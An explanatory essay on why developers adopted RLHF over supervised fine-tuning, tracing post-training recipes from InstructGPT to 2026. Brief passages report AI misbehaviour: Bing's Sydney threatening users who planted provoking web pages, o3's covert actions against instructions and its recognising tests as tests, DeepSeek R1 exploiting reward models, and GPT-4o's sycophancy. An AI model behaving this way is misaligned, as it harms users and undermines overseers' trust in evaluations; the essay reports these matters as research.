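The Llama 2 paper says that many of Meta's researchers initially preferred supervised annotation because it gives the model more information per example, and that reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning proved effective for the time and money it took. They explained that annotators vary in skill and a model trained on demonstrations learns from the worst annotators as well as the best, but people agree much more about which of two answers is worse. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations of its own and went on to collect more than a million comparisons.

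As Raschka outlines in *LLM Training*, ChatGPT and Llama 2's chat models were trained with the same basic three-step procedure. For Llama 2, though, Meta used only rejection sampling in the early rounds and added PPO near the end. A good part of what Meta called RLHF was therefore supervised training on answers that a reward model had picked, much like FeedME.

### What it cost

Computing costs did little to discourage any of these companies from using RLHF. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT added about 0.13% to the computation already spent on GPT-3, and PPO added about 1.6%. PPO used about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but the difference is small for a company that has just paid for the base model. It matters more to a small laboratory that downloads its base model for free and pays only for fine-tuning.

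These figures leave out the labellers and engineers. They also leave out the burden on people who do safety and moderation work for language models, who often face sustained exposure to disturbing material, as Ziems and colleagues point out. SFT on safety data requires some of this work too, but a company that keeps attacking its latest model and rating the results needs it done continually.

### Would a supervised ChatGPT have done as well?

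Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, later doubted that RLHF mattered much commercially. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making models more profitable. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix the obvious problems.

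Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also rejected the idea that someone else would soon have done the same. He pointed out that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other laboratory focused on capabilities to set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

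Christiano replied that the improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 had been real but modest. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users, made it easy for anyone to try, and shown it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka argued that good supervised data would have been much more trouble to produce and would have given OpenAI less precise control over what the model did, including whether it made controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano disagreed. He wrote that demonstrations give finer control over what a model is learning to do, and that OpenAI had surely collected them for ChatGPT anyway. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models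 were far weaker. But he conceded that supervised fine-tuning "is worse", so the two disagreed about how much worse it was.

Another commenter suggested a way to reconcile them. Perhaps RLHF does only a little to improve good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and perhaps companies decide what to release largely by how bad the bad ones are. Someone else replied that it depends on the use, since a person who generates five drafts and keeps the best one doesn't care how poor the worst is.

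Users' impressions differed too. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, attributed the excitement about ChatGPT to its free and convenient chat window. Matthew Barnett, another researcher, had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive. He tried ChatGPT on its first day and thought it was clearly better at conversation. A third commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, had noticed the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002.

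A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began insulting and threatening its users. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took the result as a sign that supervised training couldn't produce a viable product. A commenter objected that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did, so Microsoft might have used poor data. Gwern added that Sydney could search the web, and users were planting pages there to provoke it. The episode is weak evidence about supervised training because Gwern was only guessing how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

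Habryka's opening claim is the easiest to reject, because OpenAI had changed the base model and the demonstrations between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and had already sold supervised models that followed instructions. His point about control is stronger, provided that someone collects the right comparisons. InstructGPT was more toxic than its supervised counterpart when prompted to be biased, because its labellers had put helpfulness first. A supervised ChatGPT would probably still have attracted a very large audience in late 2022, but it might have produced more of the bad answers that newspapers report. The size of the difference is unknown, because OpenAI has not published a version of ChatGPT whose training stopped after SFT.

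Habryka and Christiano eventually agreed about ChatGPT's overall effect on investment in AI. Habryka had estimated that it increased investment by about $10 billion, which Christiano found absurd until he learned that Habryka was counting a total of $200–500 billion a year. He could accept a rise of 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much of the increase was due to RLHF. Habryka put it at half or more.

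### People, tools and a product to copy

RLHF also spread because people who knew how to do it changed jobs. Christiano says that Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first project instead of a simulation. Geoffrey Irving started the team that first applied the method to language models. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and Irving moved to DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow. Three of the early adopters, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, were therefore hardly independent judges of whether RLHF was the best choice. Habryka made a similar point in the thread, and said that RLHF teams with no link to Christiano's would be better evidence that the method would have caught on anyway.

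The early researchers chose RLHF for research reasons, not because they had found SFT inadequate for products. Christiano wanted to show that a system could learn from expensive human judgements at all, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical. More ambitious schemes for supervising AI, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, depended on this kind of learning. The language-model team had to build a good deal of software to make RLHF work, so OpenAI already had the code and the experience when customers later needed models that followed instructions.

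Christiano thinks RLHF would have arrived regardless. He believes that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka doubted this, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercialisation. Meta's adoption of RLHF fits Christiano's view better, since its researchers were sceptical at first. But by then they could copy ChatGPT, which UBS analysts estimated had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

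Smaller developers copied ChatGPT's answers instead. Mukobi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that SFT powered many open models, while the top-tier models used RLHF. But a model trained with SFT could still depend on RLHF indirectly. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, one of the best-known open models of that year, from 52,000 demonstrations that text-davinci-003 wrote for less than $500. Alpaca's own training used no reinforcement learning, but it imitated a model that had been trained with it.

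### The recipe after ChatGPT

The three-step recipe soon changed. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers trained their models after pretraining. In the table, RLVR means reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks answers.

| Model | Date | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
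| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, then rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on selected answers, more reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on agentic tasks and on general requests |
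| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of learning from more than ten specialist models |

Meta dropped PPO after a single generation. It reported in its Llama 3 paper that SFT, rejection sampling and DPO were more stable and easier to scale, and that DPO needed less computation than PPO and worked better. Meta still used a reward model to choose which answers to train on. Most open developers also settled on SFT followed by DPO, while closed developers, according to Lambert and Timbers, kept using many stages of RLHF.

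All of these recipes still include SFT. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, but used it as a source of reasoning behaviour for R1 rather than as a separate product. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* advises developers to start by seeing how much they can achieve with SFT. Many specialised models use only SFT, sometimes with just 1,000 to 10,000 good examples.

AI feedback replaced some of the human judgements, as it had at Anthropic since *Constitutional AI*. Part of AI feedback's apparent advantage over SFT may come from the choice of model used to write the SFT answers. Researchers found in early 2024 that SFT on answers from a sufficiently strong model could do just as well. They warned against extending this finding to human feedback, because people find it harder to write good answers than to compare them.

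Reasoning models came next. DeepSeek R1's training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with SFT used to pass on and tidy up the resulting behaviour. This strengthened the position of reinforcement learning but weakened that of human feedback, since a program can mark mathematics more cheaply than any labeller and a confident tone doesn't affect its marking.

By 2026, several developers had moved to what Lambert and Timbers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Training one model on mathematics, code and agentic tasks together eventually makes it trade one skill against another. So the developer trains a specialist for each domain, usually by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and has a single general student learn from them all. The student writes its own answers and training minimises

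$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_T(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the specialist for that kind of prompt. If the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the specialist would have given 0.05, that token adds 2.3 to the sum, and training tends to make it rarer.

This combines SFT's token-by-token signal with RLHF's training on the model's own text. The formula is the same as RLHF's KL penalty, except that the specialist replaces the SFT model and there is no reward term. If a specialist has reached the ideal RLHF policy for some reward, a student that copies it perfectly learns the same policy without using the reward model or raters in its own training.

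Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced this approach in January 2026 with about six specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten in April. MAI-Thinking-1, from June, instead merges three specialists by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on their written reasoning, then finishes with another round of reinforcement learning.

### Training on written rules

SFT has regained some of its role in safety training. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to teach reasoning models the company's safety rules. The researchers gave a model a prompt together with the relevant rules, and it reasoned about the rules before answering. A second model, which also had the rules, graded the results, so no person wrote or labelled any of the answers. The researchers kept the best examples, removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the reasoning and the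 answers. The trained model then had to recall the rules by itself, much as in context distillation.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with the second model as the judge. They showed the judge only the final answer, so that training would not directly reward reasoning for looking good. Each stage alone improved the models' scores on avoiding forbidden content over those of the untrained model, but not as much as both stages together.

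In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, used the same method to make models less likely to act covertly against their instructions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also identified tests as tests more often, which may account for some of the drop.

The supervised stage may have had the side effect of making o3's reasoning hard to read. Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who had seen that reasoning at several points in training, thought this stage was the most likely cause, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. This is one person's judgement, reported second-hand, but it suggests that demonstrations can change more than the behaviour they are meant to teach.

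### What human preferences still do

Human comparisons remain useful for tasks that a program can't grade, such as writing a letter of condolence, but they can play a small part in training. In the final stage of training DeepSeek R1, a program rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, while reward models fitted to preferences scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses to ordinary requests. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained with them for longer. A program that checks arithmetic is much harder to exploit, which is one reason developers can run that kind of training for so long.

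In its May 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI described fine-tuning a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked them. OpenAI had made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year. A company that updates a model this often has good reason to want reward signals it can reweight.

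OpenAI did not publish the weights or say how many of the judgements came from people. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from the same month, lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits, without saying how much each contributed. The 2026 recipes detailed enough for outsiders to follow come mostly from companies that release their models' weights, so they may not match how ChatGPT or Claude is trained. "Human feedback" in a system card could mean a reward model fitted to a million comparisons, as at Meta in 2023, or a few hundred labels used to check an automatic judge.
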